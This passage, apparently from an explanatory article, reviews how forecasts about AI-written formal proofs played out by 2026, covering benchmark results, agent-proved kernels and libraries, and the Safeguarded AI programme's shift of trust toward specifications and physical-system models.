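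Omohundro replied to Dickson's post that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The forecast about theorem proving was right. In late 2025, on a benchmark described in *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 27% of the specifications in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. Within a year, agents had written the proofs about xv6 and more than a hundred software libraries.

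The prediction about applications has come true only for software. The large AI-written proofs of 2026 are about kernels, libraries and cryptography, and none shows that an AI system will make safe decisions. No one has yet demonstrated Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn a powerful network into verified code on a frontier model.

The two researchers were also wrong about which work would be hardest. In 2023 they divided producing proof-carrying code into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving it correct. They thought writing and proving the code were the "really hard" parts, and wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. For xv6, agents wrote most of the proof, while people spent much of their effort on specifications and abstractions. Ammann expects the same in Safeguarded AI, with trust resting more on specifications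 and assumptions as agents take over the proofs. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people examine those specifications and assumptions.

Ammann distinguishes between the scale of verification (how close verified systems come to real use) and its scope (the kinds of system that people can model). The scale of software verification grew enormously in 2026. Extending the scope to physical systems is still one of the programme's aims, and its researchers are working on mathematical languages that could describe a power grid controlled by a neural network. A verified kernel could protect that controller from interference, but proving that the controller keeps the grid stable would require a model of the grid.
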